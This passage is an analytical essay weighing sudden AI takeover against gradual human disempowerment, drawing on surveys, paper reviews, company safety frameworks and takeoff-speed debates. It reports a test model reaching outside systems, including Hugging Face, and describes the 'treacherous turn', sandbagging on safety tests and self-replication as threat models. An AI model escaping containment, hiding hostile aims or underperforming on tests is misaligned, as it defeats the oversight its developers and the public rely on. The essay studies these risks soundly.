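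Another of her examples is a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the same paper as an example of the narrow focus. Kulveit and colleagues claim that deliberate misuse and abrupt action by misaligned systems have "motivated most of the work on AI existential risk". They include in this work both technical research on keeping AI systems honest and governance work such as rules for testing models. The two citations don't conflict, because a person can want to test for dangerous capabilities without expecting a sudden takeover. But if one paper can illustrate both the widening and the narrowness, any estimate of how much work goes into each kind of catastrophe will depend heavily on who classifies the papers.

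What people write about may also differ from what they expect to happen and what they work on, and there is some evidence on each.

### What researchers expected in 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 prominent researchers on AI safety and governance. Most worked at organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five (56 per cent) replied. The results appeared in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

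Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had been responsible:

- a single hostile superintelligence quickly becomes able to dominate the world
- many systems that seek influence fail catastrophically (Christiano's "bang")
- systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future (Christiano's "whimper")
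- developments in AI make a war between humans worse
- somebody deliberately misuses AI.

A further option, for other scenarios, received the highest median probability, 20 per cent, while the medians for the five named scenarios all lay between 10 and 12.5 per cent. Christiano's slow failure therefore had about the same median as the single superintelligence, although Clarke, Carlier and Schuett thought the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than any of the others. If the surveyed researchers were neglecting slow failure, it was not because they thought it especially unlikely.

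Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. For the superintelligence scenario, a quarter of the answers were at or below 5 per cent and a quarter were at or above 20 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of respondents gave at least three of the scenarios no more than 10 per cent each. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (certainty like that about a fair die).

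The wording may have understated how much people worried about slow failure. It excluded from Christiano's whimper any case in which the superintelligence scenario or the bang also occurred, but Christiano thought his slow failure could turn into his sudden one. Suppose a respondent gave a 30 per cent chance to a catastrophe that began as a slow loss of control, and expected two-thirds of such cases to end in a sudden breakdown. The survey would record 20 per cent for the bang and 10 per cent for the whimper.

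Sixty-nine per cent of respondents also said they now thought the superintelligence scenario less likely than they had in their first year in the field. They may have lowered their estimates because newer scenarios seemed likelier, rather than because they had found a flaw in the old one. If all 75 respondents answered this question, about 52 had lowered their estimates. That would be only 39 per cent of the 135 people asked if none of those who did not reply had done the same.

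The surveyors advised readers to treat the results only as "signposts", partly because the scenarios could overlap. The survey is also six years old, and it asked about probabilities rather than how people spent their time. A researcher might give slow failure a high probability and still work on sudden takeover because it seemed easier to address.

### What the published papers are about

A much larger body of evidence suggests that most published work on AI safety is about neither kind of catastrophe. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed mostly peer-reviewed research. They searched the Web of Science and Scopus databases for papers on AI or machine learning whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found more by following citations from eleven influential works. Of the resulting 2,783 papers, they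 kept the 383 that were mainly about AI, were motivated by safety and offered something of general use.

They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. From the most to the least common, these were:

1. noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its data contain errors
2. lack of monitoring, including systems whose workings nobody can inspect
3. misspecification, where developers misunderstand what a system must do
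4. lack of control enforcement, including goals that do not match human preferences
5. unsafe exploration, where a system learns by trying dangerous actions
6. adversarial attacks, where someone designs inputs to fool a system
7. changing conditions, which differ from those in training
8. undesirable behaviour, such as a system that tampers with its own reward.

The last and smallest group includes the few papers that directly discuss existential risk, with theoretical arguments about how a malevolent superintelligence might arise or be contained. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues ordinary safety engineering, as practised in aviation or medicine, and that it is wrong to equate it with existential risk.

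This is consistent with Kasirzadeh's earlier claim, which was about work on existential risk rather than all work on AI safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of the 383 papers were about existential risk and 18 of those were about sudden catastrophe. Sudden catastrophe would then be the subject of 90 per cent of the papers on existential risk, but less than 5 per cent of all the AI safety papers.

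The eight types describe how a system can go wrong and do not separate fast disasters from slow ones, so research on any of them could bear on either. Better monitoring might expose a system planning a takeover, or it might reassure managers enough that they hand over decisions sooner. None of the types covers a society in which every system works but people still lose their influence. The closest is a strand of the fourth, on whether a system is safe in the wider setting where people use it.

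The search might have missed such work even if there had been plenty of it. An economist's study of how automation affects voters' bargaining power would have appeared only if it contained one of the search terms. The databases also do not cover the online forums where researchers on existential risk do much of their thinking. Christiano's account of his two failures, the comparison of seven takeovers and the survey all appeared on such forums. The search ended on 1 November 2023, before *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and *Gradual Disempowerment* came out. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that leaving out the forums, most preprints and much company research limits their findings. Their review is good evidence about academic engineering but much weaker evidence about the people Kulveit and colleagues were criticising.

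### What AI companies set thresholds for

AI companies' safety frameworks are more useful here because they commit the companies to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

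One sign that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement is that it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. The company fears that new dangers would then appear faster than its staff could identify them. The framework also names five areas for further research, including models' ability to copy themselves and survive without human help, and their ability to do badly on safety tests deliberately. None of the eight areas is about people gradually losing influence over the economy, culture or the state.

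The framework gives five criteria for deciding what to track. The table applies them to the case from the previous section, in which competing firms hand their decisions to AI systems over forty years while everybody remains alive and comfortable. The verdicts in the last column are not OpenAI's.

| Criterion | What it requires | The forty-year handover |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from an AI capability to severe harm | Met on several published accounts, if the loss counts as severe harm |
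| Measurable | Tests of capability that closely track the danger | Doubtful, because the danger depends on how firms use the systems |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars | Not met, if nobody is hurt and the economy grows |
| Net new | An outcome that was impossible with the tools of 2021 | Probably met |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly put right | Met, once people can no longer take control back |

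The last criterion covers slow disasters if they are irreversible, because it uses the word "or". The definition of severe harm is a bigger obstacle to including the handover. It is based on deaths, injuries and dollars, and by those measures the handover could look like a great success. Kulveit and colleagues expect this problem in their milder version, where growth and apparent prosperity may hide the loss of power.

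Even with a better definition of harm, a threshold would be hard to write for a process in which no single model makes much difference. In the forty-year case, people's share of important decisions falls by 7 per cent a year. If a company released two models a year and had a fifth of the market, each model would account for a fall of less than 1 per cent, so a threshold applied to each model separately could allow all of them.

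Before 2025, OpenAI also tracked persuasion, which is closer to the slow erosion of culture and politics. It removed the category because it believed many of the challenges needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level", and because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. It still prohibited political manipulation through its products and investigated misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework divided safety experts, and that those who praised it on social media liked its clearer categories and greater emphasis on AI that replicates itself or evades safeguards.

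OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion is sensible, since a company cannot repair public debate by adjusting one model. But the same argument would remove almost every slow failure from a company's list of risks, leaving governments or others to deal with them.

Manipulation reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In company documents, "loss of control" usually means that people can't reliably direct a system or shut it down, which differs from what Christiano and Kulveit fear. In the forty-year case, the directors of each firm could shut down their system at any time, but they would then go bankrupt.

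Other leading companies chose similar hazards. In its 2025 versions, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covered weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and added a threshold for models that someone could use to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. That threshold comes closest to covering a slow failure of culture, but it still concerns severe harm from the misuse of a particular model. Neither company had a threshold for the loss of human influence through ordinary, lawful use, though both revise these documents often.

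### Jobs in one chapter and control in another

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote to inform policymakers, covers a broader range of risks. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts loss of control as a malfunction, and effects on employment and human autonomy as systemic risks. Its informal reviewers included Dafoe, Hendrycks, Maas and Whittlestone, whose earlier work covers structural causes, competition and boring apocalypses.

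This arrangement includes slow harms, but it splits gradual disempowerment between two categories. The process begins as a labour-market problem and ends as a loss of control, though no machine has malfunctioned. A minister who read about employment might prepare retraining schemes, and a colleague who read about control might fund tests of rogue AI. Both would be reasonable, but neither would protect people's influence if machines later took the jobs people had retrained for.

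### New work on slow failure

In August 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?* described gradual scenarios as a new class in the literature on existential risk. It names four accounts from 2025, by Kasirzadeh, by Kulveit and colleagues, by Krook, and by Ishizaki and Sugiyama. Some of these focus more on uninterrupted progress towards a technological singularity than on how people lose power. The class was not entirely new, since Christiano had described a slow failure in 2019 and Bostrom had written his eleven steps nearly two decades earlier. But four accounts in one year suggest that the topic was attracting more attention, as Kasirzadeh had said.

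*Gradual Disempowerment* also proposes a research programme, mainly on how to protect human influence, how much influence people have already lost, and how large numbers of AI systems, firms and governments behave together. This differs from the usual safety work of making one model honest or testing whether it can build a weapon. The paper acknowledges that nobody had "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

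Spending and staff numbers would be a better test of whether slow catastrophe has been neglected than counts of papers, but they would be hard to compile. For example, Kasirzadeh's work on the review of safety papers was supported by AI2050, a programme of the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences. She is one of the best-known writers on slow failure, but the review mostly covers everyday faults in machine learning, so the grant could count as funding for slow catastrophe, general safety or neither. Work on interpretability, which aims to explain what happens inside a model, would be just as hard to classify.

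### After the incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to outside systems during an internal test of its hacking ability, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI responded by restricting its models' network access and permissions and strengthening the sealed sandboxes in which it tests them. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

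On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

These responses all concern containment, and they were expensive. Monitoring can show that an agent has left its sandbox, but it would not flag a system that chose suppliers and hired staff exactly as its owners wished. OpenAI's thresholds had concerned little besides abrupt failure since April 2025, so the incidents gave an existing priority more urgency and more computing power.

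It is harder to judge whether the incidents had the same effect on researchers elsewhere. News coverage follows emergencies, and a slow loss of influence will seldom cause one. A fair test would compare the topics of new grants and papers in the year before the incidents with those in the year after, which had barely begun.

The breach also only partly fits the familiar story of a sudden takeover. It was abrupt, but it did not require a superintelligence or end civilization. Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, it could be one of the smaller disruptions that wear down a society's resilience. An analyst could classify the breach under either hypothesis, much as Kasirzadeh and Kulveit used the same paper on testing to make different points.

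Some of OpenAI's later statements did mention human influence. On 29 October it reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that one of them was "human agency". Under this value, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI admitted that its current models did not yet fully live up to the document. But even if a model followed the human agency guideline perfectly in every conversation, millions of users could freely decide to delegate more of their work to it, and their combined choices could lead to gradual disempowerment.

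OpenAI later asked other leading developers to agree on limits to keep AI within human understanding and control, according to РБК-Україна's Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, and the first requirement would be that people could adequately monitor the system's behaviour. OpenAI said it would be better to give up superintelligence than to risk losing control of humanity's future.

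The proposal addresses one cause of slow failure, the competition that can push companies into risks they would rather avoid. Its common rules would keep cautious developers from losing business to reckless ones, much as Bostrom's tax on growth was meant to protect people with hobbies. But the rules would apply only to developers, and in the forty-year case the pressure falls on the firms that buy AI. Those firms could go on replacing their managers with systems that had passed every test.

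## Reasons given for putting sudden catastrophe first, and replies to them

No single author has made a full case for dealing with sudden AI catastrophes before slow ones. Bostrom supplied the argument from a fast takeoff and the premises of several other arguments. In most of these arguments, though, readers take the last step themselves, inferring a claim about priorities from a fact about sudden disasters when they try to explain why the field developed as it did.

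### A fast takeoff and a decisive lead

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff the least likely. His reasoning starts from a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Engineers supply nearly all the effort at first. Once the system contributes more than they do, it speeds up its own improvement, as an enhanced upload would, unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast as optimization power.

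The best developed of the six reasons is Bostrom's own. A fast takeoff is much more likely than a slow one to give one project a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for complete world domination. If two laboratories are six months apart and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before its rival starts. If it lasts ten years, they overlap for nine and a half years, and departing employees, spies and published papers can spread the leader's methods. If one project did gain a decisive advantage, the goals of one machine would determine almost everything, so it would make sense to work on those goals first.

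Hanson disputed the idea in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that innovation consists mostly of small improvements spread across an economy, so one project is unlikely to outgrow everybody else. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson's position has lost some of its relevance because he expected AI to begin with uploaded brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading. Christiano later argued for gradual progress in Hanson's place.

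Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the better one, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse superintelligence would already transform the economy and give its owners nearly as much military power. Whoever built the better one would then face rivals who were almost as well equipped. Christiano counted a takeoff as slow if world output doubled within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth of about 19 per cent a year over those four years, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

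Defenders of a sudden jump point to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to cities and science. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises Christiano's reply that evolution selects for fitness rather than intelligence, and only for improvements that help at the time, so an ability can stagnate for ages and then advance quickly when it starts to improve fitness. On his account, engineers who want intelligence from the start should find the easy improvements earlier.

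Continuous progress can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes an older forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. It would become significantly superhuman within another year. The article compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which also has no sudden steps. A one-year lead would be a quarter of those four years, so a project with that lead might gain a decisive advantage without any sudden jump in AI progress.

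Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, described AI progress in May 2026 as "continuous, and medium-fast". She thought this pace had its own danger, because it gives some people time to realize that controlling a superintelligence would be useful and to plan for it, but may not give governments time to respond. A small group would then hold the decisive advantage, as in Bostrom's third shriek. The philosopher William MacAskill, who attended the 2012 and 2013 seminars for Bostrom's book, told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years, with a very rapid rise in abilities soon afterwards.

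By Hutchinson's account, Christiano has been right about continuity so far. That doesn't settle the dispute, because Bostrom's argument is about the period when AI systems do most of the work of improving themselves. Progress in recent years was smooth while people still directed the research, which is roughly what both sides would have predicted.

### One good superintelligence as a cure for the rest

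A second reason for working on the first superintelligence is that, if people build it well, it can deal with the slow dangers afterwards. Bostrom stated the premises in 2002, when he wrote that superintelligence would reduce other risks and that a friendly one could serve as the singleton that prevents a whimper. He did not conclude that people could safely ignore whimpers until a friendly superintelligence exists, which would require several further assumptions.

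The guardian machine has to arrive before human influence has eroded too far. Christiano's slow failure and gradual disempowerment both begin with AI systems well short of superintelligence, so people might have lost much of their influence by the time a guardian was ready. The machine also needs enough power to restrain everyone else, which would probably require a decisive lead. If several laboratories produced equally good systems within a few months, each system might serve its owners faithfully while all of them competed. The people who set the machine's goals must know what deserves protection and care about it. Finally, those goals must last. If each of these four conditions had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 41 per cent.

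Bostrom once suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best course over time, which would be a reason to worry less about the makers' knowledge. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi compare this idea to a planet's gravity. A passing object either escapes or falls all the way in, and a society that starts out good enough might likewise end up close to ideal. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to hear any argument that could change his mind. The owners of an obedient superintelligence could do the same.

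MacAskill and Assadi expect that machines will be able to preserve their goals by checking themselves against exact copies. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of their paper, was less sure, because a machine that keeps learning may revise its concepts, which would change the meaning of its goals. For example, a machine told to protect "persons" would one day have to decide whether the word covered a million copies of one uploaded mind. If the commenter is right, nobody can rely on the guardian for very long. But if machines can preserve their goals, any mistake in those goals becomes permanent, so the makers would have to settle in advance the questions about value they had hoped to postpone.

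### No second attempt

Bostrom repeated in 2013 that trial and error cannot deal with existential risks, so people have to get their precautions right the first time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a narrower version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can practise only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, and that the first system strong enough to do so may behave differently from all of them. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms.

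Bostrom's version of the argument covers every existential risk, so it gives sudden ones no special priority. An irreversible whimper allows no second attempt either. The argument favours sudden catastrophes only if slow failures leave time for correction. That added premise is an inference, and it fits poorly with his 2002 paper, where he wrote that the only feasible way to avoid an evolutionary whimper might be to prevent it from starting.

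A slow failure can leave people almost as few chances to correct it as a sudden one. The number of attempts they get depends on when they notice the danger and how long it takes to find out whether a remedy works. In the earlier example, competing firms hand their decisions to AI over forty years. Suppose that people recognise the danger in year 15 and lose the ability to run the firms themselves in year 25. If it takes eight years to pass a law, enforce it and see whether it works, they have time for one attempt. If they had recognised the danger in year 5, they would have had time for two.

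People may, on the other hand, get some practice at handling sudden failures. OpenAI survived the Hugging Face breach of summer 2026 and changed its controls afterwards. If progress is continuous, there may be more failures of this kind before any system can do irreparable harm. They will help only if the more dangerous system fails in similar ways, and Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that it might not. He described a "treacherous turn", in which a hostile machine behaves well until it is strong enough to strike, much like Christiano's influence-seekers. A long record of good behaviour would then be poor evidence of safety. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is much stronger if machines can do this than if dangerous tendencies usually show up early.

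Trying to get everything right in advance can itself do harm. Bostrom warned in 2013 that people might use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or restrictions on civil liberties, and that this could easily increase existential risk overall. Emergency powers meant to stop a bang would cause a crunch or a shriek if they entrenched a regime that nobody could remove.

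### How far people agree about extinction

Another reason for putting extinction first is that almost everyone thinks it would be terrible, while calling a future a shriek or a whimper requires a contested view of what is valuable. Readers can also draw this argument from Bostrom, who defines extinction in purely descriptive terms and lists many moral outlooks that oppose existential catastrophe. He does not conclude that extinction should come first, however, and regards the other classes as comparably serious.

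The agreement has exceptions. Bostrom notes that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. He also cites the philosopher James Lenman, who argued that it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon. Some philosophers have tried to ground a duty to prevent extinction in what we owe earlier generations for their sacrifices. In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) replied to one such argument that it was unclear what realising the benefits of a sacrifice meant, and that its assumption that certain "existential benefits" exist and matter was unsupported.

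People who agree that extinction is bad may also disagree enormously about what it is worth risking. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone, the launch lengthens the average life when

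(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. About 170,000 people die every day, and from this perspective everybody dying at once is bad in much the same way as everybody dying one by one over the coming decades.

Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97 per cent risk. When he allows for safety research that reduces the danger over time, waiting is often better, though usually for less than ten years. In many settings, the best strategy is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He leaves future generations for later work, and counting them could reverse the result, since a delay of a few decades would make almost no difference to them. Nearly everybody accepts some version of the moral case against extinction, but it supports very different policies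 depending on whose interests count.

Hutchinson also concentrates on extinction because it is certain to last. The effects of most other things people do now tend to "wash out" within years or centuries, so nobody can predict how they will affect the very distant future. Ben Millwood replied, in a comment on her post, that preventing extinction has a lasting effect only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there. Otherwise it only delays the end. For example, if the risk remained at 1 per cent per century, a world saved today would last another 10,000 years on average, far short of the trillions of years Hutchinson has in mind.

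In the same discussion, MacAskill also objected that AI systems that took power from humanity would still spread through space, and that some humans would probably survive. Existing civilization uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few machines with even a slight preference for keeping people alive could easily do so. He put the chance that the human species would survive such a takeover and still exist after 2100 at more than 50 per cent, perhaps 80. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, thought there were compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely result. If MacAskill is right, the agreement about extinction helps little in judging a sudden AI takeover, because people would have to ask how good a future the machines would create, the same contested question they must ask about a whimper.

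### Problems that fit in a laboratory

Much of the interest in single AI systems probably comes from researchers' ability to experiment on them repeatedly. A researcher who suspects that a model has a hidden goal can test the model, change its training and test it again, whereas nobody can rerun thirty years of an economy to find out which law would have kept people in charge. This explanation is an inference about researchers' motives, and Bostrom did not offer it as a reason.

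In 2013 Bostrom feared that if more money became available for research on existential risk, too much of it would go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods. Machine superintelligence and totalitarianism were among his examples of subjects that might be neglected. Researchers can now test some of their ideas about superintelligence on real machine learning systems, which has made sudden AI failure easier to study. Slow failures are still as hard to study as superintelligence was in 2013.

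Ease of study is a legitimate consideration, because working on an important problem is a waste of time if nobody can influence it. But the number of people already working on the problem matters too. MacAskill guessed that the effective altruist and AI safety communities gave AI safety ten to a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as they gave the danger that a few people would use AI to take power. Suppose that two problems are equally important, that one has a hundred times as many researchers, and that each new researcher's contribution is inversely proportional to the number already there. Even if the neglected problem is ten times harder to make progress on, the next researcher will achieve ten times as much by choosing it.

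People can also study parts of slow failure. The commenter who doubted the permanence of machine goals suggested starting with economists' research on why some historical events have lasting effects, and with *The Narrow Corridor*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book on how liberal states emerged from a contest between government and society. MacAskill and Assadi propose fairly ordinary legal measures, such as requiring governments to renew major treaties on space and digital rights periodically, and temporarily banning claims to resources beyond Earth. A government could write such rules without a theory of the ideal society. It is harder to know whether they would work, but laboratory tests have a similar weakness, since they show how one model behaves now and provide less evidence about its successors.

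### Do dramatic futures seem likelier than they are?

In 2002 Bostrom warned of a "good-story bias": people judge which futures are realistic partly from films and novels, so they probably overestimate the likelihood of those that make good stories. A critic could argue that this bias may also have influenced what researchers in the field chose to study, since a machine that rebels against its makers is a better story than a company that lets software choose its suppliers.

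Bostrom's own example suggests instead that the bias favours stories of struggle, with villains and a chance of victory, and has little to do with speed. He asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilization taking its place. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes repelling robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. The table applies his test to several cases, but the verdicts are not his.

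| Scenario | Good story? | Adjustment to one's first impression |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight an army of robots | Yes | Less likely |
| A superintelligence kills everyone before anyone notices | No | More likely |
| A small group seizes the world with AI | Yes | Less likely |
| A rebel defies a permanent tyranny | Yes | Less likely |
| Firms hand their decisions to AI over forty years | No | More likely |

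Correcting for the bias therefore raises the estimated probability of some sudden catastrophes as well as some slow ones. Bostrom noted that it could even raise the total. The researchers surveyed in 2020 also did not think slow failure especially unlikely, so if the bias affected them, it affected their choice of subject more than their estimates.

Other pressures may lead people to emphasise less sudden dangers. Hutchinson suspects that people who worry about extinction have a perhaps unconscious incentive to talk more about the concentration of power, because many of their new allies find it more plausible. Biases of either kind are a reason to recheck an argument, but they don't refute it. Films about a fast takeoff, for example, don't weaken Bostrom's case for one.

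### Maxipok and the value of surviving futures

Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb for making an okay outcome as probable as possible, is neutral between sudden and slow catastrophes, though it can look like a formal statement of the preference for preventing sudden ones. A whimper prevents an okay outcome just as a bang does. Bostrom contrasted maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Since no action can rule out vacuum decay reaching us from a distant galaxy, under maximin everyone should simply enjoy themselves while they can.

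What maxipok leaves out is how good the okay outcomes are. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, separates the chance of "Surviving" from "Flourishing", the value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best that is feasible. Surviving means avoiding near-term catastrophes that leave the future worth roughly nothing, including permanent disempowerment. The value of the future is the product of the two, as Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* explains. (Forethought is the research organization that published both pieces.)

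For illustration, MacAskill takes an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future worth 10 per cent of the best. Making survival certain would then add 2 per cent of the best possible value (0.2 × 0.1), while making every surviving future ideal would add 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. In general, if *S* is the chance of surviving and *F* the value of a surviving future, the ratio is

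*S*(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *S*)*F*),

which is greater than 1 whenever *S* is greater than *F*. Nobody can make every future ideal, but in the example, raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as removing all risk to survival.

MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is that people may be unable to do much to improve the future if humanity survives, and he claims only that such work is of similar priority to preventing catastrophe. The comparison also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. A future worth 10 per cent of the best might well be one of Bostrom's flawed realizations, in which case preventing it is already a priority under maxipok. The disagreement is clearer for a future worth, say, 60 per cent, which is not an existential catastrophe on either definition but still falls far short of the best.

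MacAskill and Assadi show that the rule can also recommend harmful actions. Imagine that terrorists with biological weapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but would permanently make society more authoritarian and reduce the value of the future by 5 per cent. To calculate the effect, they divide the gain in expected value from any action into two parts:

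(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

*P*₀ and *P*₁ are the chances of avoiding existential catastrophe without and with the action, and *K*₀ and *K*₁ are the corresponding values of the future if catastrophe is avoided. If *K*₀ is 1, the government adds 0.01 to expected value by improving safety and subtracts 0.05 by making the future worse, a net loss of 0.04. Under maxipok, only the gain from safety counts, so the rule favours the government.

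The second part would hardly matter if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call "Dichotomy". One defence of it is that good societies supposedly tend towards the ideal. Another is that value has an upper limit, so that a hundred billion happy people living freely in a peaceful world might be close to the best possible future. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the badness of suffering has no matching limit. With some 10²² star systems within reach, even a minute chance of a future that filled them with suffering would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so this defence would not support maxipok.

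A third defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, so a future that misses it is worth almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi find the evidence mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, which supports the claim. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which counts against it. Even if the claim is true, different groups may divide up space. If those who wanted the best use controlled a third of the resources, the future would be worth about a third of the maximum.

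That division could last if settled star systems are easy to defend, as Hanson also expected. MacAskill and Assadi therefore think that decisions this century about AI, space and the rights of digital minds could affect the value of everything that follows. They consider such permanent commitments at least as likely this century as extinction.

Several readers of *Against Maxipok* defended the older rule, maxipok. One objected that a rule of thumb cannot be false, only more or less useful than its rivals, and that a weaker assumption than Dichotomy may be enough to support it. If most of the bad commitments that people could make permanent would leave the future with less than 10 per cent of its potential value, those commitments are themselves existential catastrophes, and maxipok will usually be a good guide. Another reader pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree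 not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures should govern it.

Priorities may already be changing. At the Existential Security Summit in February 2026, MacAskill asked participants where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. The 16 who answered ranked the concentration of human power through AI first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. This is a small sample, and those who chose to answer may not have been typical. The ranking is also weak evidence that they put gradual catastrophes ahead of sudden ones, since a group of people could use AI to take power within days.
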